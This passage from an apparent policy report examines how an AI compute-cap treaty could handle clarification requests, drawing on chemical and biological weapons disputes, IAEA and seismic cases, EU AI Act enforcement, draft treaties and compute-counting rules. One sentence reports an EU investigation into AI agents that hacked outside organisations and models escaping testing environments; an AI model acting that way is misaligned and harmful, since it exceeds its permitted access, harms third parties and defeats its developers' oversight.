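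The Russian foreign ministry's spokesperson called the request a provocation two days later. Russia's formal answer, which arrived on 18 October, denied the charge. According to the summary that Germany (2023) gave the other members, Russia said that the soldiers in the broadcast had used smoke grenades and incendiary ammunition, both legal, and that the K-51 tear gas grenade on screen was one that Russian troops had found when they captured Ukrainian positions. Most of the reply accused Ukraine of preparing chemical "provocations". It also asked Germany, which was not fighting in the war, for information about incidents there.

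Russian sources soon undermined the story about the captured grenade, though it wasn't absurd, since soldiers do pick up enemy munitions. Germany's *Verbal Note No. 36/2024* (2024) reproduces a Telegram post of 22 December 2023 in which a Russian marine brigade described dropping K-51 grenades on enemy positions to smoke the defenders out. After Western media noticed the post, someone deleted it, and a new post defended the practice. In the same note, Germany complained that it still had no "meaningful or credible response".

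By then Germany had gone to the council under paragraph 3 of Article IX (Germany 2024) instead of paragraph 4, which carries the ten-day deadline. That choice may have given the accusers less leverage. Russia also took its own questions to the council. According to Chalmers and Wingo, neither side had asked for a special session by the spring of 2024.

The table sets out the formal exchanges over Navalny and tear gas for which both dates are public.

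| Request | Sent | Answered | Verdict of the side that asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia to Germany, on Navalny | 23 September 2020 | 2 October 2020 | Unsatisfactory |
| 45 states to Russia, on Navalny | 5 October 2021 | 7 October 2021 | No attempt to answer |
| Russia to the UK, Germany, France and Sweden, on Navalny | 7 October 2021 | 18 October 2021 | "Bereft of substance" |
| Seven states to Russia, on tear gas | 9 October 2023 | 18 October 2023 | "Insufficient to alleviate our concern" |

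Russia can therefore point to a decent record of replying on time. In July 2026 its envoy to the OPCW said that Russia gives all its clarifications on time, according to the Russian state agency РИА Новости's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026). An AI agreement that measured compliance with a clarification request by whether a reply had arrived would have rated Russia fully compliant.

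Physical evidence from Ukraine moved the tear gas case forward. Under a separate provision, a member state can ask the OPCW's secretariat for technical help, and Ukraine did so. By March 2026, three reports from such visits had confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in grenades from the front line, according to *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (Korczynski, 2026), delivered on Germany's behalf at the council. In November 2026, Ukraine circulated a report on a September 2024 incident in which, by its account, a Russian drone dropped a gas grenade into a Ukrainian trench. OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed CS in samples from the scene. Thirty-four countries and the European Union then called on Russia in a joint statement to stop, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of* (2026). Russia still denies using illegal munitions and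 accuses Ukraine of using them.

Laboratory tests can identify tear gas, but not who dropped it. According to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026), Russia's envoy attacked the report on its weaker point, who was responsible, claiming that it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The countries that signed the joint statement asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, after three years of questions to Russia had failed to do so.

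### Two meetings about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no technical body that can judge compliance, so consultation is nearly all it offers. A member that suspects a breach can call a formal meeting of all the parties. This has happened twice, and Chalmers and Wingo describe both meetings.

Cuba called the first formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1997, after finding an outbreak of a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, in December 1996. A few months before the outbreak was found, a Cuban airline pilot had reported an American aircraft releasing a substance over the island. Cuba argued that the insect was new to the country, that the size of the outbreak was consistent with the date of the flight, and that the plane had crop-spraying equipment. The United States replied that its pilot had released smoke to make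 himself visible to the Cuban aircraft. It produced the flight manifest and the plane's specifications to show that the spray tanks had been full of fuel. It also suggested other ways the insects could have arrived, including storm winds from the Bahamas and ordinary trade.

Eighty-one member states attended the three-day meeting in Geneva that August and had a month afterwards to send written views. Only North Korea concluded that the United States had broken the treaty. The others found the evidence insufficient or inconclusive. The officials in charge reported that they could not reach a "definitive conclusion" because of the technical complexity and the time that had passed. Cuba let the matter drop.

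This may be the closest a formal request has come to working. The accused state gave a specific explanation and supported it with documents, and nearly everyone who looked at them declined to find it guilty. But the manifest and the specifications came from the United States, and nobody outside the American government could easily have confirmed that the tanks held fuel that day. A developer's own training logs would have the same weakness. They can make an innocent account detailed and consistent, but a sceptic will always point out that the developer kept them.

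The second meeting, in 2022, went worse. Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of running illegal weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories that the US Defense Department had helped to fund. Its complaints included the number of cholera and anthrax strains at one institute, research on migratory birds, and an American patent for a drone that releases mosquitoes. Russia had first questioned both countries directly. When the United States said that parts of the supporting documents were too blurred to read and asked for better copies, Russia called the formal meeting instead. It submitted 184 pages of scanned documents and 23 working papers, 13 of which were versions of its original questions.

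Ukraine and the United States brought scientists and lawyers who addressed every area of concern, though not every question. They also pointed out that Russia had done similar research and held similar patents. The meeting reached no consensus. Russia and seven other states declared the questions unresolved in a joint statement, which the United States said had circulated before the meeting. Russia then asked the UN Security Council for an investigation. Russia and China voted in favor, three members voted against, and ten abstained. In December 2023 the United States announced that the consultation was "completed and closed", but Russia has continued to repeat the accusations.

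### Answering a question with a question

Counter-requests recur in these cases. Some came before the formal accusation, as with Russia's 2020 demand to Germany, and others came with the answer. They seem to turn a dispute about one state's conduct into a dispute between equals, and to give the accused a complaint of its own when the replies to its requests are unsatisfactory. They also add paperwork, and Chalmers and Wingo warn that a flood of documents can overwhelm smaller states, which may then give up on judging the matter or accept something false.

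Russia rarely said in its requests that it doubted the other state's compliance with the treaty, according to Chalmers and Wingo. It asked many small questions whose answers could together cast suspicion. Neither treaty limits what a state may ask or attach, so neither stopped this. The test-ban treaty's penalties for frivolous requests apply only to inspection requests, so they would not stop it either.

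Banning counter-requests altogether would be a mistake in a compute dispute, because an accused developer has good reason to ask how the analysts reached their estimate. An AI agreement could allow that question as part of the reply. If the accused state wants to ask how many chips the requesting state's own laboratories have, the agreement could require it to open a separate case, while the deadline for its own answer still applies.

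It also matters who confirms the original suspicion. Forty-five states signed the Navalny questions after the OPCW's laboratories had confirmed the nerve agent, while seven signed the first tear gas request, when the secretariat had reached no conclusion of its own. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that the technical finding may explain the difference. An attack on a famous politician probably attracted more signatures anyway, but a requesting state would still be wise to have neutral technicians check a compute estimate before it sends its questions.

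### Two explanations that outsiders could test

The accused states in these exchanges mostly offered explanations that others had to accept or reject without being able to test them. In two older disputes, both outside Article IX, a technical finding looked like evidence of cheating, but outsiders could test the accused state's innocent explanation.

In 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, swabbed surfaces for dust at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and later at a workshop in Tehran. Laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium in the samples. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is usually 3% to 5% in power reactor fuel and at least 20% in highly enriched uranium. Iran said it had never made any highly enriched uranium. The obvious inference was that it had made some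 in secret.

Iran said the particles had come into the country on second-hand centrifuge parts bought through foreign middlemen. This contradicted its earlier statement to the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges without foreign help. But the new explanation could be checked, because if it was true, other equipment from the same supplier should carry similar particles. The trail led to Pakistan, whose centrifuge designs and parts the engineer A. Q. Khan had sold abroad, and in 2005 Pakistan let the agency take samples from Pakistani centrifuge components. That September, the IAEA's director general reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched particles had come from. He could not reach a firm conclusion about all of the contamination, particularly the particles of low-enriched uranium.

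The result cleared Iran of only one suspicion. That same month, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear work for years. A developer could likewise have a true explanation for part of a compute gap and still have broken the agreement in another way.

The other case began on 16 August 1997, when seismometers in northern Europe recorded a small shock of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its nuclear test site. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site that month, and some officials suspected a nuclear test. Russia, which had signed the test-ban treaty the year before, said it was an earthquake.

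Seismologists could check without Russia's cooperation. They used the waves' arrival times at stations in several countries to locate the source under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University also compared the recording from Kevo, in northern Finland, with the same station's recording of an earlier nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya. An underground explosion pushes outwards on all sides and produces strong compressional waves but relatively weak shear waves, while a slipping fault produces strong shear waves. The August event had the strong shear waves of an earthquake, and a much smaller shock followed about four hours later, as an aftershock would. By November the CIA had consulted outside experts and concluded that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site.

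In both disputes the decisive evidence came from material that the accused state had not supplied and could not alter. Iran did not supply the Pakistani components, and Russia could not alter an old recording in a Finnish archive. The comparison also had to be able to count against the accused. If Iran had enriched the uranium itself, a close match with Pakistani equipment would have been unlikely, and an explosion at the test site would have produced a recording like the old one. Chemical analysis alone could not have settled the captured-grenade story, because a K-51 grenade contains the same gas whichever army holds it.

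An AI developer's claims differ in how well outsiders can check them against evidence the developer doesn't control. If the developer says its methods are better, outsiders can't check that unless it hands something over. A developer that credits its model's ability to another company's model is in a position more like Iran's, because a third party has that model and can compare the two. An earlier version of the accused model that thousands of people downloaded before the dispute would be as hard to tamper with as the Kevo recording, but a saved version that the developer produced only after the accusation would deserve much less trust.

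Third parties can be slow, though, and they have their own interests. The seismologists, who already had their recordings, needed a few months. The IAEA needed about two years to get from its first particles to a comparison with Pakistan's components, and it depended on a government that had reason to be embarrassed by the results. Under a ten-day deadline, Iran could have offered its explanation and named the supplier, but nobody could have finished testing the explanation.

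## What AI law and draft AI treaties provide today

No state has yet used a treaty procedure to question an AI developer's training compute. The nearest working equivalent is in European Union law, under which a company can contest a classification based on compute and answer formal accusations before it is fined. The draft AI treaties cover inspections in some detail but contain much less about explanations that might make an inspection unnecessary.

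### Contesting a classification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable kind behind chatbots. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider, the company that puts it on the European market, must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against attack.

A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's official online text of *Article 51*. The Commission can change this threshold, which its web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists as "currently under review".

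The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. To contest the classification, the provider must include with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

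The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to judge these arguments. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The provider must produce the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the obvious argument is that the provider's model is less capable. The Commission expects providers to support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training hasn't finished. It also strongly advises them to describe the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the processing of the data and the training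 techniques.

The Commission will not exempt a model on the basis of existing or promised safeguards, since the risks they are meant to manage remain.

A model slightly over the threshold probably has the best chance, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Leading models now far exceed that figure. Grok-3, for example, took about 42 times as much compute as a model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP. A company that released a 1.1×10^25 FLOP model today could probably use public benchmarks to show that the model was well behind the leaders, unless its training methods were unusually efficient.

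A provider that contests must still meet its duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the provider has been bound since its model crossed the threshold. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when the provider hears of the decision. An AI treaty that allowed runs above a cap as long as states declared them could copy this rule by treating a disputed model as above the cap until the two sides had settled the matter, so that the responding state gained nothing by answering slowly.

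The Commission can also reverse an acceptance after a new notification. The provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention has no comparable provision, because it does not require anyone to rule on whether an explanation was true.

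No contested classification had become public by early December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that no provider has contested one. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it receives or its decisions on them, so if a provider won, the public would see only a list without its model.

### When the compute figure itself is in dispute

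A provider that contests its classification has usually accepted the compute figure, which it supplied itself. Its notification must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the provider calculated it, and the European Commission's guidelines contain rules for that calculation. The provider disputes that a large amount of compute implies a very capable model. A developer accused of breaking a cap, by contrast, will insist that it used little compute, though it may agree that its model is excellent.

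In the worked example, the declared figure and the forensic estimate are both above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU would classify the model the same way under either figure, and European officials would not need to decide which was right.

The EU could still face a dispute about the amount. Suppose a company believes it used 8×10^24 FLOP and so does not notify the Commission, while outside analysts estimate 5×10^25. Under Article 52, the Commission can classify a model on its own initiative if it learns that the provider should have notified it of the model. According to the guidelines, it may also fine the provider for failing to notify. Such doubts are realistic, since Epoch AI could not confidently rule out 22 models that were probably under the threshold.

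The contest procedure would not suit this company, because it is meant for arguments that accompany a notification and the company says it never had to submit one. Article 52 also lets providers ask for a reassessment six months after designation, if they have "objective, detailed and new reasons", but only for models that the Commission designated for their capabilities or impact. A model classified because of a missed notification does not qualify, so the company would have to make its case about FLOP in the Commission's general enforcement procedure or in court.

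The evidence the Commission suggests for a contest would still help here. An official who knew the number of parameters and the number and length of the training examples could make the usual size-based estimate and compare it with the provider's figure. The check would be weak if both numbers came from the same company, but it would catch an inconsistent account.

### Requests for information

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its power most like a clarification request is in *Article 91* (European Commission), which lets it demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

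Under Article 91, the AI Office "may" hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, but the provider has no right to one. The article doesn't specify how long the dialogue should last, what it should cover or whether anyone must keep a record.

A formal request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can have its lawyers reply but remains fully responsible for what they supply. The Commission chooses the deadline, whereas the chemical convention sets it at 10 days and has no automatic penalty for a bad answer. Fines would have helped somewhat against a story like Russia's captured grenade, but few treaty bodies have that kind of power over states.

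The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. More than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received requests, but the Commission did not publish the full list, according to a 2026 article by Zhang Ying on the Chinese business site Huxiu about unreleased AI models.

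The first real test of these powers is the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, which does not concern compute (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). One question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a company's testing environment, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A treaty that capped training compute could not work with such an exemption, because the breach would happen during training, possibly months before a release.

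If the answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient, the AI Office can examine the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It may first hold a second dialogue about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. It can then appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do.

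For a dispute over compute, an Article 91 request for documents would probably be more useful than an evaluation. Even full access to the weights would not reveal the number of training tokens. The regulation's examples of access don't include training logs or chip records, although the list is open-ended. An Article 91 request could cover those logs directly.

### Answering a preliminary finding

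Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send preliminary findings and let the provider reply. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the detailed rules. The provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing. It can request an extension, with reasons, before the deadline, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

The reply may not exceed 50 pages. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are "proportionate in number and length". Russia attached bulky files to both its answer about Navalny and its complaint about Ukrainian laboratories. A similar rule in a treaty would not stop a state from giving an evasive answer, but the answer would be quicker to read. The rule would also leave room for an AI developer's training logs, which could be very large and would count as evidence.

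A provider has twenty-one days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, more than twice the ten days the chemical convention gives a state to answer a clarification request. The difference is larger in practice, because the Commission will often have questioned the provider long before issuing any preliminary findings, while a state may first hear of the matter through the clarification request.

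The accused company can also see the evidence, but only after it receives the findings. It is entitled to every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists or technical experts can see the full file, and the company must hire them and give the Commission their names. They can read the unredacted documents, in some cases only at the Commission's premises, and cannot pass the contents to the company. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

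A forensic compute finding might well need this arrangement. Suppose analysts calibrated their estimate on a competitor's confidential training figures. The accused developer would want to check the calibration, and the competitor would not want the developer to see the figures. An outside expert could check the arithmetic for the developer without revealing the figures. But the engineers who understand the accused model best could not look at the evidence, and the expert could not describe it to them. Outside experts have one week after gaining access to request a non-confidential version of a document for their client, and the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

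A similar rule might have weakened Russia's complaint in the Navalny case that the public report omitted the substance's composition, because named specialists could have read the composition in confidence. But a government's nominee may lack the independent career and reputation that a company's outside expert has, so the accusing states would have had more reason to fear a leak.

The right to see the file does not cover the internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to risky models. If the findings relied on a compute estimate from the panel, the provider should receive the estimate, at least in redacted form. The provider would have no right to the panel's drafts, where an analyst might have recorded doubts about the estimate's error range.

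In urgent cases that risk serious damage, the Commission can act without waiting for an explanation. After only a preliminary look at the evidence, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. It can also reopen a case if its decision to close it was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A provider that deleted its training logs after a year or two could therefore lack the records it needs to respond.

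### Inspections in the draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published the most complete draft of an AI treaty with a compute cap. It is much stricter than the AI Act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Training Grok-3 took 460 times the upper limit. The plan relies mainly on finding and monitoring AI chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

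*Article X* of the draft treaty inspired by the book *If Anyone Builds It*, published on the book's website, sets out the inspection rules. States, whistleblowers and the treaty agency's own analysts can supply evidence of a violation. The Executive Council, the governing body, considers the evidence and can request more information, propose a challenge inspection, or do nothing. A majority of the council must approve an inspection, and each party can face at most 20 a year unless the council changes the limit.

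The request for information is the only chance to give an explanation, and Article X has almost no rules for it. The table compares this request with the two procedures that governments have already adopted.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention, direct request | EU, preliminary findings | MIRI draft, council request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 10 days | At least 21 days | None set |
| Standard for the answer | Sufficient to answer the doubt | Correct, complete and not misleading | None set |
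| Accused sees the evidence | Not required | Yes, partly through outside experts | Not required |
| Who judges the answer | The requesting state | The Commission | The Executive Council |

Once the agency calls an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. The chemical convention allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive. During the 24 hours, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. These measures suit a chemical plant or a warehouse of chips better than training logs, which someone could delete or send over a network without leaving the building.

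Under the draft, the United States and China would at first be the council's only members, so a majority would require both votes. As Article X is worded, neither country could face an inspection without voting for it until the council grew. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, which could delay an inspection unless the agency had agreed on a list beforehand, as the draft asks it to do.

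Scher and colleagues at MIRI emphasize access because they assume that the parties distrust one another and that a forbidden run could contribute to a catastrophe, so a long correspondence could do more harm than an unnecessary visit. Their draft would restrict research into better training algorithms as well as large runs. Inspectors would check that permitted runs used only approved methods, and novel methods would be treated as evidence of forbidden research. A developer that explained a compute gap by saying it had found a much more efficient algorithm would therefore be admitting to a different violation.

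In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose taking the decision to accuse away from states. They examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47.4% of cases, against 4.9% for bilateral treaties. They recommend a new organisation that would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. An anomaly in the compute data could trigger a challenge inspection automatically.

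They argue that states tend not to request a formal challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect. The tear gas case fits this pattern, since the suspect was itself a great power and its accusers spent years asking questions. An automatic trigger would also spare a small country from making the accusation. Under the chemical convention, the secretariat can already take its own doubts to the council, but it has to consult the state first. A trigger that led straight to inspection would remove that consultation.

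A trigger would have to tolerate errors, however, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave its calibration to later work. Suppose it applied to estimates made from released models and fired whenever the whole 90% error range was above the declared figure. If analysts had measured the range correctly and the errors fell evenly on both sides, it would fire on about one honest declaration in 20. The agreement would need a quick way to deal with those cases. One model is the test-ban treaty, which allows 72 hours for an explanation after an inspection request, and this would work just as well for automated requests.

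Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that inspectors at the existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap would also hurt an agency that only read documents, because judging whether a claimed improvement in training methods is plausible takes people who could have made the improvement. The EU already has few such people. Its AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

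Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a more modest bargain between the United States and China. Both would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring, but neither would have to stop. Laboratories would keep tamper-evident records. If the evidence suggested a breach, a joint secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit with agreed limits on what inspectors may see. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, wants a "rapid challenge process" and graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. He sets no deadlines for the process and doesn't describe how the accused side would reply.

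He wants speed because a regime that discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". By that standard, every finding based on a released model comes too late. Such a finding can still matter, because a developer that broke a cap once may be preparing a bigger run, and the answer to a clarification request could decide whether anyone looks for that run. But the case for a very short deadline is weaker once the model is public than while a suspicious run is in progress.

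Daley also worries about the political effects of doubt. Any measure that makes cheating easier to detect may reveal secrets, so states limit access, and the remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access. He notes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, and that both numbers were political judgments. A clarification procedure could lead to the same kind of dispute if the requesting state could call every answer inadequate. He suggests that the two sides test the monitoring methods together and agree on the error rates before anyone is accused.

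More recent initiatives haven't filled the gap. By October 2026, Finland and Norway had gathered 20 other countries behind an international body to monitor AI safety, with the EU's support and despite American resistance to international regulation. Uuk's account of the body mentions neither a compute cap nor a way of handling accusations. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams could check training records before a suspicion became a dispute. Martino Lena thinks such access is necessary but not enough, because companies still partly define compliance for themselves. Training compute raises a similar problem, because officials and a developer could read identical logs and reach different totals if they had never agreed which operations to include.

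## Explanation one: the two sides count compute differently

A developer and its accusers can both calculate correctly and still disagree about a model's training compute, because they may multiply different quantities or include different work. If the analysts included something that doesn't belong in the total, correcting this lowers their estimate and weakens the finding. If the developer left out something that does belong, correcting this raises its declared figure, which narrows the gap but concedes part of the accusation. In the worked example, the declared figure of 6×10^25 FLOP can rise by a factor of only 1.67 before it reaches the cap of 10^26.

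### The two formulas

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, reports that it is usually between 20% and 60% for language models. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a language model that took 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, so at 50% utilisation the run took about 6.6×10^23 FLOP.

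The size-based method is the shortcut that outside analysts usually use:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train a network on one token. The network first multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many, or four more. The shortcut ignores some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the shortcut gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25.

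When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. An accused developer could point to this difference, but the analysts' error range probably already includes it, in which case the developer shouldn't get credit for it again.

An engineer might also make the cruder mistake of counting a fused multiply-add as one operation instead of two, which would turn the 6 in the formula into a 3 and halve the declared figure. If the developer in the worked example had done this, its declared 6×10^25 FLOP would become 1.2×10^26 under the usual convention. The gap would shrink from a factor of 6.7 to 3.3, but the developer would be over the cap.

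### The European Commission's counting rules

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines has the most detailed official rules for what belongs in the total. The rules apply to the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, but a treaty could adopt them. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Work | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
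| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access, including samples the developer discarded | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | Not required |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Not required |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Not required |
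| Exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer threw away | Not required |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not required |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not required |

The rule on discarded samples can greatly change the total. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Generating a token takes only the first two of the six operations per parameter. If the model generates its own data and all the samples are the same length, generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 of them takes 60. The total of 260 is more than four times what the size-based formula gives for the same 10 samples.

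The Commission exempts public data because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. But the wording seems to let a developer publish a dataset it generated and then leave the compute used to generate it out of its total. A treaty that copied the rule would have to specify whether a developer could still do this after another state had accused it.

The Commission lets developers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The margin exists partly because developers may have to report before training finishes. In the worked example, it would mean that the true figure could be as high as 7.8×10^25 FLOP, still under the cap. The analysts' lowest estimate, about 1.3×10^26, would then be 1.7 times the highest figure the margin allows, instead of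 2.2 times the declared figure. But a developer that declared 9×10^25 FLOP could have used 1.17×10^26 without misreporting. A treaty with a hard cap would need to specify whether such a run broke the agreement, and it could reasonably require more precision once training had finished.

Other rulebooks count compute differently. Like the Commission, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, counts operations equally whatever their numerical precision and excludes calculations repeated to save memory. It also excludes discarded versions of a model and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a project used. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any synthetic data that could train other models too,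 the opposite of the Commission's rule for private data. They argue that such data resembles any other dataset, and that filtering makes the compute behind it hard to attribute.

Broader counting rules mostly affect the developer's figure. The analysts' size-based formula covers the tokens that passed through the finished model, and neither failed experiments nor rejected samples change the number of parameters. If the two sides agreed to include such work, the declared figure would rise but the forensic estimate would not change. The effect on capability-based estimates is less clear, because they depend on the counting rules that the developers of the reference models used.

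### One model, two totals: DeepSeek-V3

A disagreement about counting can easily lower the forensic estimate if the accused model is a mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The effect can be large. In DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes how many of the model's layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component, the router, sends each token to eight of them. Each token also uses a shared expert and the other parts of the network.

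DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens for the main run, so the size-based formula gives two very different answers:

- with all parameters, 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0×10^25 FLOP;
- with active parameters, 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

The larger figure is 18 times the smaller. It is about six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, while the smaller is a third of the threshold. The released files contain 685 billion parameters, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), so an analyst who counted them all would overestimate by slightly more. The extra 14 billion belong to a module that predicts several tokens at once.

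The active count is right, because the chips do no work on the experts that a token skips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a more detailed figure of about 250 billion operations per training token, compared with 222 billion from the shortcut. At 250 billion per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.7×10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but uses all of them on every token, so it takes 2,448 billion operations per token.

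The chip records support the same conclusion. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days on the 2,048 chips it used. A comment in the LessWrong thread *artemium's shortform* puts the H800's peak at about 1.4×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Running at that speed for all the reported hours, the chips would have done 1.4×10^25 operations. The total that counts every parameter is more than four times that, so the reported hours could not have produced it. The total that counts only active parameters implies a utilisation of 23%, or 26% with the figure from Zhao and colleagues. Chips are typically half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for some of the work. Even if it had used them throughout, the utilisation would have been 47% to 53%, still within the normal range.

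*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) ran a similar check with its own formulas. It predicted 2.9×10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. All of these checks start from numbers that DeepSeek published, so they show that its account is consistent but not that it is true.

The Commission's guidelines don't quite settle how to count compute for a mixture-of-experts model. They define the parameters in the shortcut as the total number, but offer it only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For other models, a developer has to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which should give the active count. Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI say that only active parts count. A treaty could avoid a dispute over an 18-fold difference by adding the word "active" to the formula.

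Competent analysts are unlikely to make the mistake with DeepSeek-V3, since anyone can download the model and see how many experts each token uses. The mistake is harder to avoid when a developer offers a model only as an online service, because analysts then have to guess what share of the model is active, and that share varies a great deal.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total divided by active |
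|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B (2023) | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 236 billion | 21 billion | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
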